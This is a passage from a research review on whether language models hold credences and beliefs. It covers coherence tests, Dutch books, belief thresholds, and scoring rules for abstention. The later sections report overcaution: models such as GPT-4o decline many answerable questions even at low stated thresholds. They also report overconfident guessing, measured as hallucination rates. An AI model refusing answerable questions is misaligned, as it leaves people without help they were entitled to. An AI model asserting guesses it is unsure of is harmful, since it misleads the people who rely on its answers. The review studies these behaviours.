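The expressions tended to be above zero when they had more positive than negative terms. Larger models gave values closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

One explanation of the human pattern, the Bayesian Sampler, assumes that a person has a coherent probability θ for each event but can consult it only by drawing a few mental samples. She combines the samples with a prior that favors middling answers. If she draws N samples and the prior has strength β, her average answer is

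(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With eight samples and a strength of 1, this equals 0.8θ + 0.1. Underlying probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 for the three terms above become answers of 0.42, 0.34 and 0.66. The first two answers add up to 0.76, which is 0.10 more than the third, although the underlying probabilities are coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths think something similar may happen in models. But an explanation based on random noise fits their data equally well, and a model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce a similar pattern. The Bayesian Sampler also can't explain every error. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, the probability of the combined range was too high given the probabilities of its parts, whereas the Sampler's pull toward the middle would make it too low.

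Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, reported more severe failures. They collected 517 uncertain claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and gave each a negation, a narrower version and a broader version. GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of cases, and Llama 3 8B's did in 94%.

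GPT-4o also gave the narrower version a lower probability than the original only 66% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. A model that gave both versions 70% failed, even though the axioms allow equal probabilities. Ties are likely when a model uses only a few round numbers.

### Unstable answers and settled incoherence

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested newer models with the rule that Yamin and colleagues had used to check diagnoses. Under this rule, an overall probability must equal the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each condition is. For example, a model's probability for a reported claim should match the figure calculated from two cases, one where the news source is careful and one where it is careless. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation. The overall probability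 differed from the calculated one by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that change with the wording from gaps that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, equivalent to about 6.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over wordings would remove much of its incoherence. Averaging would help Gemini less, because its gaps scattered around values other than zero. DeepSeek V4-Pro had almost no gap on most problems and a persistent gap on a few.

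We would expect noisy measurements of coherent credences to produce gaps scattered around zero. Persistent gaps are better evidence that the model's credences, if it has any, are themselves incoherent.

Within every model, larger gaps were associated with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because when two answers should agree but don't, at least one must be wrong. Still, the gaps give researchers a way to find a model's least reliable answers without knowing the correct ones.

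### Breaking a norm and not being subject to it

The argument against credences is that credences obey the probability axioms and a model's numbers don't, so those numbers aren't credences. If the first premise means that credences *should* obey the axioms, the conclusion doesn't follow. Drivers should obey the speed limit, but someone who breaks it is still driving. If the premise means that only numbers that obey the axioms count as credences, the argument is valid, but it also rules out credences in people, whose numbers violate the axioms too.

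In the best-known demonstration of human incoherence, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first can't be more probable. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, compares people and GPT-5 on this and related rules. As its title indicates, it describes their patterns as different, which doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5's errors are worse.

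Jessica's blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) recounts a talk on medical decisions by language models. Someone in the audience objected to the word "beliefs", and the speaker answered that it isn't clear people's beliefs are consistent either. This is a good reply to the argument from incoherence, but it gives no positive reason to attribute credences to models. Our confidence that people have credences never depended on their being coherent.

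Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two ways of not being rational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she is subject to norms of rationality and fails to meet them, whereas a toaster is *arational* because those norms don't apply to it.

They argue that a model with only pretraining is generally arational too. Its task is to learn its training text, which contradicts itself. If many documents affirm a claim and many others deny it, the model could assign a number above 0.5 to both the claim and its negation while doing its task properly. Once post-training gives the model the aim of being truthful, assigning those same numbers is a failure.

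On this view, we can't tell whether a model has beliefs from whether its answers are coherent. An arational model, which has no beliefs, could give the same incoherent answers as an irrational one. A pretrained model that had learned from perfectly consistent text might also satisfy every axiom and still lack beliefs, because truth would not be the standard for its internal states.

### The accuracy argument

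To explain why coherence becomes a norm for a model that aims at truth, Hofweber and colleagues use an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It adds up the quadratic penalty, or Brier score, for each credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.72 in p and 0.40 in its negation. We can compare this pair with the nearest coherent one:

| Credences in p and not-p | Penalty if p is true | Penalty if p is false |
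|---|---|---|
| 0.72 and 0.40 | 0.2384 | 0.8784 |
| 0.66 and 0.34 | 0.2312 | 0.8712 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth by 0.0072 whether or not p is true. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever the world is like. No coherent set has such an alternative under this scoring rule. An agent that wants accurate credences therefore has a reason to avoid incoherent ones, even if it never bets.

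For a proposition and its negation, the avoidable penalty is (s − 1)²/2, where s is the sum of the two credences. The penalty is 0.0072 when they sum to 1.12 and 0.08 when they sum to 1.4, so small violations incur very little penalty. Becoming coherent also guarantees only a minimum improvement, and a credence of 0.66 in p is still poor if p is false.

The accuracy argument can't support the claim that incoherent numbers can't be credences. Its conclusion is that incoherent credences are worse than coherent ones, which makes sense only if an agent can have incoherent credences.

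### Models trained on controlled text

Hofweber and colleagues point out that it is hard to test whether a model meets these norms. A model trained to be truthful may give contradictory answers because it is incoherent or because it has accurately learned contradictory text. Researchers can separate the two explanations only by controlling the text the model learns from.

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which behaved like "is smaller than" and "is larger than". They hid the relation in a sentence and took the probability the model gave to each relation as the model's credence. The models were incoherent despite learning from consistent texts, so contradictions in the training text can't be the only cause of incoherence.

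Betz and Richardson then had each model generate texts expressing its provisional beliefs and trained it on them, which gradually made its credences more coherent. With continued training of this kind, the models could also take in new evidence and adjust related credences in rough agreement with Bayes' theorem. A model that learns by predicting words can therefore become more coherent than it was initially, though a language with two relations is a very easy case.

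*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, which also uses synthetic text, offers an explanation for the initial inconsistency. It found that models form a judgment on each sentence in proportion to how many texts affirm it. Suppose one author accepts both p and q, a second accepts only p, and a third accepts only q. Each author is consistent, but a model that followed the majority on each sentence would affirm p, affirm q and deny "p and q".

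This explains contradictory yes-or-no answers better than it explains incoherent probabilities. The proportions in the example are coherent: 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for p and q together. They could become incoherent if authors left some implications of their views unstated, because the proportions for different sentences would then come from different groups of authors. The study found more inconsistency when the training texts left implications out.

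Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trained a model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from facts in Wikidata, a public database. They could then calculate exactly what an ideal Bayesian would believe after seeing the same data. According to Hofweber and colleagues' summary, the model's probabilities appeared to track the degree of incoherence in the text, which they take as largely favoring the view that rational norms are effective. But a model that had merely learned its text would do the same, so the result hardly distinguishes a rational model from an arational one.

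Hase and colleagues also edited the model, changing its weights so that it gave a new answer to one question. Its probabilities for related facts did not change as the ideal Bayesian's did. This may be evidence about editing more than about belief. Hase and colleagues themselves ask why a little extra training on one answer should resemble any process by which a model revises its beliefs. If a surgeon could implant a single opinion in a patient's brain, the patient's other opinions might not fit it either.

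### Goldstein's argument that models can never be ideally rational

All these results concern particular models, which later training might improve. Goldstein argues that predicting the next word and estimating a probability are different tasks, and that this difference makes incoherence unavoidable however large a model becomes. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely they are:

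| Probability of the hypothesis | Likelihood of A | Likelihood of B | Likelihood of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each of the three hypotheses is coherent. Goldstein also assumes that the model's next-token probabilities are *semantically coherent*, meaning they reflect the same underlying view whichever question the model answers. When asked how likely A is, the model gives the answer "30%" a probability of 0.4 and the other two answers 0.3 each. If it always gives its most probable answer, it answers 30% for A and 40% for B. But the second and third hypotheses both put "A or B" at 30%, so that answer has a combined probability of 0.6. The model therefore answers 30% for "A or B", which is incoherent because it is lower than its answer for B alone.

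A bookmaker can exploit these answers with tickets that pay $100. The model buys a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $30. It must pay any winnings from the first two to the holder of the third, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could avoid the loss by averaging the hypotheses, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". Goldstein argues that the most probable answer to a question about likelihood need not be the average.

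The argument works only if the model is uncertain which number to state. Goldstein expects this uncertainty to persist because training rewards a spread of probabilities over possible next words and discourages extreme ones. But GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answers in Andrews and Sarkar's study, so its incoherence must come largely from something other than this uncertainty.

Sampling makes a model contradict itself even more often, as Goldstein notes, but it also weakens the argument in one respect. If the model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, its average answers over many runs will approach 21%, 25% and 46%. A researcher who took these averages as the model's credences would find them coherent. A model that reasons before it answers could also list the hypotheses and calculate the averages itself, leaving only one number as a likely continuation. Goldstein allows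 that a model might settle on such an average internally, but doubts that training would produce such a model.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that models can't be *ideally* rational. People aren't either, and Goldstein accepts that almost all theories of belief allow some incoherence, so he adds a second argument. When people depart from what their beliefs and desires would lead them to do, we can put it down to noise or particular biases. Goldstein says a model's departures are neither, because its token probabilities explain everything it writes, which leaves less for beliefs to explain.

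This second argument does bear on whether models have credences at all, but it is weaker. The Bayesian Sampler explains people's answers with a sampling process, and nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs. In addition, token probabilities explain an answer only after someone has computed them for that exact prompt, but Smolin and Wilder could predict capable models' answers to new kinds of prompt from a single inferred number, without knowing those probabilities.

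Goldstein also objects that a model picks its words by how probable they are, whereas people's beliefs combine with desires to make some actions more attractive than others. But he grants that a network could in principle calculate the value of each action internally and set its token probabilities to match. In that case, the final step of choosing a word wouldn't show what had produced the probabilities.

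### How much disorder each account tolerates

No account can reasonably require a real agent to be completely coherent. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking a set of credences for full coherence is an NP-complete problem, a kind that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. Anyone with many logically connected opinions would have to leave some connections unchecked.

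The accounts are compatible with different violations. On the strong betting account, each proposition's price defines the credence in it, so prices of 0.40, 0.3833 and 0.8167 are three incoherent credences. The account is incompatible with two prices for the same proposition, so an irrelevant remark about coffee that changes a price is a bigger problem for it than a failure of additivity.

Comparativists care about the order of the numbers, and pulling the numbers toward the middle doesn't change their order. The conjunction fallacy is more serious for them because no probability function ranks "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". Freedman and Toni's results about narrower and broader claims therefore matter more to a comparativist than their results about negations.

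A strict preference-based account that relies on Savage's theorem allows no incoherence, since a single preference cycle violates his axioms. Functional-role accounts and interpretationism allow approximate coherence. A functionalist can accept incoherent numbers if evidence still moves them in the right direction and they still guide action. An interpretationist can accept them if credences still predict and make sense of what the model does. For a primitivist, no amount of incoherence logically rules out credences, but incoherence can make them a poor explanation.

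None of these accounts gives a figure for how much incoherence is too much. One practical test is to compare the incoherence with the differences in confidence that someone wants to explain. If some of a model's probabilities have to move by 20 percentage points to become coherent, they might still distinguish near certainty from strong doubt, but they could hardly support the claim that the model is 70% rather than 60% confident. Incoherence of 0.2 points would not undermine that claim, though other kinds of error might.

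The kind of incoherence matters too. An interpreter can allow for a regular distortion, such as probabilities pulled toward 0.5, or for consistent errors on a few topics. But if the model's probabilities varied as much between two wordings of one question as between questions about unrelated propositions, knowing the proposition would not help us predict the answer, and there would be nothing left to interpret.

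Low incoherence alone isn't evidence of credences. A program that answers 0.5 to every claim and its negation passes the negation test perfectly. When Dragonevskiy trained models against an opponent that looked for Dutch books, incoherence between claims and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration solved this. Andrews makes the related point that tests of rationality don't establish what goal a model's behavior serves.

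### Whether the answers belong to one believer

A Dutch book counts against an agent only if that agent accepts all the bets. If one person would buy a ticket for 0.60 and another would sell it for 0.40, a trader can profit from the difference, but neither person is incoherent. Most of the evidence above combines answers from separate conversations, so its strength as evidence of incoherence depends on whether the believer is the model or the individual conversation.

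Dragonevskiy shows how a perfect text predictor could be coherent in each conversation but not across them. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who affirms p and half from one who denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20%. After a formal question, the predictor should give p a probability of 0.8, because the first author is probably writing. After an informal question, it should give 0.2. A trader can buy a bet on p at 0.20 in an informal conversation and sell it at 0.80 in a formal one, keeping 0.60 whether or not p is true. More data of the same kind won't remove the incoherence, because the prediction is already perfect.

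Hase and colleagues also ask whether models are more like agents or like simulators of many agents. If the model simulates a different author in each conversation, the two probabilities may belong to two simulated believers, or to no believer at all. Someone who wants to know whether p is true still has a problem, because the style of the question is not evidence about p.

Andrews and Sarkar's results fit the idea that coherence is a property of a conversation. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Filbry and colleagues likewise found fewer violations within a single conversation. But the model could have estimated the probabilities of the four basic ranges and added them to get the rest. That method could give it coherent credences or only make its answers look coherent.

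Treating each conversation as a separate believer doesn't entirely remove the incoherence either. GPT-OSS-120B's answers hardly varied between repetitions, so if a new conversation had opened with any one of the 14 questions, the model would probably have answered it much as it did before. Each conversation therefore has incoherent dispositions before the first question, even if the model would make its later answers fit its earlier ones.

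Goldstein asks whether a person would have rational beliefs if her betting dispositions were incoherent but she always bet consistently with the bets she remembered. She might have no settled credences until someone asked, or she might have incoherent ones that she corrects as she goes. A researcher could try to tell which is true of a language model by asking about the combined range first in some conversations and last in others. If the first answer always determined the rest, the model's credences would seem to form during the conversation. If the model instead revised its first answer when a later answer conflicted with it, that would suggest it had an opinion about the other events before anyone asked.

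## Setting a threshold for belief and assertion

We could know all of a model's credences, and know that they were coherent, without knowing what it believes outright. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that her train will be late may believe that it will be, or she may have no settled opinion. The simplest way to connect credence and belief is to treat believing a proposition as having a credence in it above some threshold. The philosopher Richard Foley named this the Lockean thesis, after remarks by John Locke. Read as a norm, it implies that believing a proposition is rational exactly when having a credence above the threshold is rational.

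The threshold can't be below 0.5, or someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain would believe both that it will rain and that it won't. Requiring a credence of 1 would be too strict, because people can believe something without being certain of it, as *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* points out. The thesis doesn't specify a figure between these limits. In some versions the threshold depends on the context, so it might be higher for a claim about a drug dose than for one about a film.

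Small measurement errors can therefore determine what a model believes. In the *Fight Club* example, the Minimal Assent Connection gave a credence of 0.72, so the model believes that Fincher directed the film if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.75. Li and colleagues found that rewording a statement changed one model's number by about 0.1 on average, which would be enough to create or remove this belief.

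### The lottery and the preface

The Lockean thesis conflicts with the rule that a rational person who believes several propositions also believes that they are all true. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and the threshold for belief is 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so a rational person believes that each ticket will lose. By the rule, she must also believe that all the tickets will lose, but she knows that one will win. A higher threshold doesn't help, because a lottery with 100,000 tickets creates the same problem for a threshold of 0.9999.

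The paradox can also arise for a model's answer to an ordinary question. Imagine a model that has these credences about when a little-known novel first appeared:

| Year | Credence |
|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.30 |
| 1932 | 0.28 |
| 1930 | 0.24 |
| Any other year | 0.18 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the model believes that the novel appeared from 1930 to 1932 (credence 0.82). It also believes that the year wasn't 1931 (0.70), wasn't 1932 (0.72) and wasn't 1930 (0.76). These four beliefs can't all be true. With a threshold of 0.8, only the first belief remains.

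In the preface paradox, a historian believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that it must contain some mistakes. If the book makes 20 independent claims and she has a credence of 0.97 in each, the probability that all of them are true is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.95, she believes each claim but not that they are all true. With 100 such claims, this probability falls to about 0.05, so she believes that at least one is false.

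The same arithmetic applies to a long answer from a language model. If a model writes biographies with 20 independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being true, about 46% of the biographies will contain at least one error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) counts an open-ended answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though it adds that it would be natural to consider how many there are. A biography could include at most nine such claims and still have at least a 75% chance of containing no errors. To include all 20 at that standard, the model would need a credence of about 0.986 in each.

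A model's errors are often related. If it mixes up two people, for example, it may get several facts wrong at once. If each of the 20 claims has a probability of 0.97, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.97, depending on how the errors are related. We therefore can't use the model's credence in each claim alone to work out whether it believes its whole answer.

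### Giving up the combination rule

Foley keeps the threshold and rejects the combination rule. The historian can rationally believe each claim without believing that all of them are true, and a model can do the same with the sentences of a biography. Small risks of error add up, so each claim can be probable enough to believe even when it is too unlikely that all of them are true.

But people rely on combining beliefs when they reason. An agent that believes each of 20 steps in a plan will work would normally conclude that the plan will work. Without the combination rule, it would have to check its credences first, which would make its outright beliefs less useful.

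In the example of the novel, the model doesn't believe its top answer, 1931, because that answer's probability, 0.30, is below any acceptable threshold. If the threshold is 0.65, the model believes that 1931 is wrong. Someone who asked only for the model's outright beliefs about individual years would learn that it believes the novel didn't appear in any of the three most likely years.

### Stability

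Hannes Leitgeb keeps both the threshold and the combination rule by requiring beliefs to be stable. In his theory, a person has a strongest belief, which entails everything else she believes. Its probability must stay above ½ if she learns anything compatible with it. When there are finitely many possibilities and she isn't certain of her strongest belief, each possibility it allows must be more probable than all the excluded possibilities combined.

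The model's belief that the novel appeared between 1930 and 1932 meets this condition. The least likely of the three years has a probability of 0.24, and all years outside that range together have 0.18. Even if the model learned that the year was neither 1931 nor 1932, the probability of its belief would be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or about 0.57. "1931 or 1932" has a probability of 0.58 but fails the condition, because its probability would fall to 0.40 if the model ruled out 1931. "1931" alone fails because its probability is below ½. On Leitgeb's view, the model can believe that the novel appeared between 1930 and 1932, but not that it appeared in 1931.

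Requiring stability also blocks the lottery paradox. A belief that rules out even one ticket is unstable, because each remaining ticket is no more likely to win than the excluded one. But this result depends on which possibilities the person distinguishes. If she considers only whether ticket 7 will win or lose, her belief that it will lose is stable, since its probability of losing (0.999) is greater than its probability of winning (0.001). A model's beliefs could likewise change when a question divides the same possibilities differently.

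The condition can also be easy to meet. It allows a model to believe all 20 claims in the biography together, because the probability that they are all true, 0.54, is greater than the probability that at least one is false. With 23 such claims, the probability that all are true would be just under 0.5, and the model could no longer believe them all.

### Purely statistical evidence

The Lockean thesis and Leitgeb's theory both use probabilities to determine which beliefs are rational. Lara Buchak argues that probabilities aren't enough, because two pieces of evidence can support the same credence without giving equally good grounds for belief. In one of her examples, a woman returns to a room to find her phone missing. Only Jake and Barbara were there, and the only relevant evidence is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The woman's credence that Jake took it should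 be about 0.91, but it seems wrong for her to believe that he did, or to blame him.

Now suppose she has no such statistics and thinks Jake and Barbara are equally likely to be the thief. A witness who is right 90% of the time says it was Jake. Her credence that Jake took the phone should be 0.90, slightly lower than before, but believing it seems reasonable. If so, no threshold can allow belief in this case and rule it out in the earlier one.

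The same difference could arise in a model. It might have a credence of 0.95 that a scientist called Ingrid Halvorsen is Norwegian, either because its training text included her biography or only because most people with similar names are Norwegian. On Buchak's view, the credence alone doesn't determine whether the model should believe that she is Norwegian. A researcher could test for the difference by telling the model that Halvorsen's family emigrated from Norway four generations ago. This should lower the model's credence much more if it inferred her nationality from her name than if it learned it from her biography.

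Not all of a model's evidence is statistical. A biography that reports Halvorsen's nationality is testimony about her, even though the model learned it by predicting words from patterns in text. Buchak's objection implies that the model's low credence that the novel appeared in 1931 may not be its only problem. Raising that credence to 0.95 would not by itself justify the belief if the only new evidence were that 95% of the publisher's novels appeared in that year.

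### Belief as a best guess

John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue that belief, in the everyday sense, is weak. It sounds natural to say "I believe it will rain, but I'm not sure", which would sound odd if belief required near certainty. Ben Holguín develops the related view that someone believes a proposition if it follows from her best guess about the question she is considering.

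On this view, a model can believe its top answer even though that answer has a probability of only 0.3. When the model is asked what year the novel appeared, its best guess is 1931, the most probable year. But when it is asked whether the novel appeared in 1931, its best guess is "no", which has a probability of 0.7. The model's beliefs would thus depend on the question, even if its credences stayed the same. A researcher would have to specify the question before attributing either belief.

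This account fits how people use the word "think", and it avoids the lottery paradox when the question is which ticket will win, because no ticket stands out as the best guess. But it makes belief a poor guide to action. A librarian who labeled the novel "1931" because the model believed it was published that year would be wrong 70% of the time. The account therefore needs a stronger notion, such as being sure, for beliefs that people can safely rely on.

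### Full belief and loose speech

Moss's *Full Belief and Loose Speech* proposes that, strictly speaking, full belief requires complete confidence, but that we often attribute it loosely. People say that a guest who came at 3:02 arrived at three o'clock, because the difference usually doesn't matter. Similarly, we can say that someone believes her car is in the garage when her credence is 0.99, as long as the remaining doubt doesn't matter for our purposes.

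This account explains why belief seems to require certainty in some conversations and not in others. During a quiz, a model with a credence of 0.97 in the date of a film might loosely count as believing it, but the same credence in a drug dose might not be close enough to certainty to count as belief for a doctor. A credence of 0.3 is too far from 1 to count as belief even loosely. The account also suggests a way to understand the preface paradox, because small departures from certainty that we can ignore one at a time may matter when we add them together.

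### Belief and assertion

Whether a model should assert an answer is a different question from whether it believes it. People keep some beliefs to themselves, and liars assert things they don't believe. A quiz contestant may say "1931" as a guess, without expecting anyone to rely on it.

An ordinary assertion does more than report a guess. In a standard account that Moss describes, the state of a conversation is the set of possibilities compatible with everything the speakers have asserted. Each assertion removes the possibilities in which it is false. A language model that answers "The novel appeared in 1931" therefore removes 1930 and 1932, even though it gives them a combined probability of 0.52. It could keep them by answering "probably between 1930 and 1932" or by stating a probability for each year.

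Philosophers disagree about how confident a speaker has to be to assert something. On one prominent view, people should assert only what they know. This would explain why it seems wrong to tell someone flatly, before the draw, that her lottery ticket will lose, even though the probability is 0.999. Others think that assertion, like belief in its everyday sense, can be appropriate at a low credence. A developer can set a threshold for a particular task without settling this debate, by considering how bad a wrong answer would be compared with no answer.

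### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing encourage language models to answer when they are unsure. For statistical reasons, pretraining leads a model to produce plausible text even when it can't distinguish true statements from false ones. For example, they expect a base model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 0.3 chance of being right therefore scores an average of 0.3 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know".

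They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's credence in its answer is c, its expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when c × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − c) × t. Expanding both sides and cancelling the shared term, −c × t, leaves c > t, so answering is worthwhile only when the credence is above the threshold.

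With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for a model with a credence of 0.8, −0.2 points for one with a credence of 0.7, and −1.8 points for the model with a credence of 0.3 in 1931. That last model should answer only if the penalty is below about 0.43. The 2025 paper mistakenly lists the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which would lower the threshold to about 0.67. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct figure.

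Other scoring rules can give the same threshold. In the 2026 version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instead gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so the expected score from answering is c − t. The paper points out that such a rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right.

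Some defenders of the Lockean thesis use a similar calculation for belief. They treat a true belief as a gain and a false one as a loss, and conclude that believing a claim is worthwhile only when confidence in it exceeds a threshold set by the relative sizes of the gain and the loss. The thresholds for belief and assertion may differ, so a model could believe an answer for the purpose of planning its next search and still have reason not to assert it to a patient.

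### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests language models, introduced the AA-Omniscience benchmark to penalize guessing about facts. A model with as many wrong answers as correct ones scores 0 on the benchmark's main index, and declining to answer carries no penalty. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as a correct one raises it, so answering improves the expected score only when the model's credence in its answer is above 0.5.

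The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. In November 2026, it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, it had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which also had the lowest rate in a ranking by Artificial Analysis. When they didn't answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra usually gave a wrong answer, while Gemini 4 Argon nearly always declined to answer.

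The rates alone don't show that Gemini has a much higher threshold for answering. Suppose two well-calibrated models are each asked 100 questions and answer whenever their credence is above 0.5.

| | Credences | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 on 50 questions, 0.1 on 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Model B | 0.9 on 50 questions, 0.1 on 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% |

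The models have the same threshold but very different rates, because B has more information about the questions it answers. Model A's rate would be the same with any threshold between 0.1 and 0.6. Overconfidence can also make a threshold hard to infer from the results. A model with a threshold of 0.9 would match A's results if it had a credence of 0.95 in answers that were right only 60% of the time.

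A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. A model can get a rate of 0% by always declining to answer. In another ranking by Artificial Analysis, a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The rate can also change a great deal without a similar change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra reduced the rate from 92% to 51% with only a modest increase in accuracy.

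Instructions also affect how often a model guesses. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini factual questions without explaining the scoring, it answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the other 63.2%. When they told it never to decline, it declined only 1.5% and answered 21.8% correctly. By Artificial Analysis's measure, its hallucination rate would have risen from about 25% to 98%. The instruction gave the model no new facts, so the simplest explanation is that the instruction changed the model's threshold for answering, not its credences.

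Estimating a threshold requires a measure of credence for each question. Kumaran and colleagues used GPT-4o's earlier confidence, which they had calibrated on other questions and which predicted when it would decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and it was equally likely to answer or decline when its earlier confidence was about 77%. The shift from declining to answering was gradual, so 77% is the middle of a range rather than a sharp cutoff. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", which could have raised the threshold.

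### Following a stated threshold

A model that applies a threshold to its credences should decline more questions as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models did decline more often at higher thresholds. But at 0.75 and 0.9, all four averaged below 0 on the scale where declining earns 0, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A model that followed the threshold with accurate credences would have an expected score of at least 0. The models must therefore have been overconfident, failed to follow the threshold, or both.

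Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to estimate privately the probability that its answer was correct, and to answer only if this was above a given percentage. They also measured its confidence separately. GPT-4o declined more as the threshold rose, but was generally too cautious. When its measured confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%, it was equally likely to answer or decline, although it should have answered every time. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions in this experiment even at a threshold of 10%, although a random choice among the four answers would have been right 25% of the time.

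The wording of the instruction also mattered. Gemma 3 27B rarely declined to answer under the original prompt, even at high thresholds, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's later responses to the threshold are therefore evidence of what it can do with a suitable prompt, not of what it normally does.

Moon separated the effect of wording from that of the threshold in 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models refused an average of 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" increased this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 *reduced* refusals, by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

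The models could have followed the threshold and still refused at a constant rate. A model whose credence is below 0.5 in nearly every answer should decline nearly every question at all these thresholds. But the models also declined some questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one, which is harder to reconcile with the rule. This happened for up to 40% of the questions, depending on the model. No fixed credence can make both decisions correct, though the stated threshold might have changed the model's credence.

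Moon also supplied the credence, showing each model its own answer with the probability that it was correct and asking whether to give the answer or decline. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged only 0.037. Some may have relied on their own assessment instead of the stated probability. But the OLMo 3 versions relied heavily on the stated probability and still had trouble, which suggests that they had difficulty applying the threshold and not just estimating their chance of being right.

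Even models that could use a supplied probability didn't necessarily apply the rule to their own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the same scale, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its refusals by only 3.4 percentage points. These results come from small models, and the strongest model in Smolin and Wilder's study switched between decisions close to the stated thresholds. A failure to follow a threshold is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks credences, because it may have them but be unable to apply a threshold to them.

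Training helped only partly. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered at least as many. After training on four thresholds, the model mostly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. However, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions at 0.75. A request for brevity shouldn't change the model's credence or the threshold, so it had not learned a general rule connecting the two.

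A developer can apply the threshold outside the model instead of relying on the model to follow the rule. Moon asked each of the 12 versions whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the probability of "True" into an estimated chance of being right, and kept only the answers above the threshold. This kept 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon took the conversion from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method kept 29% of answers at 0.75 and scored worse than declining every question. The threshold was too lenient for the new questions because the same probability of "True" meant a lower chance of being right.
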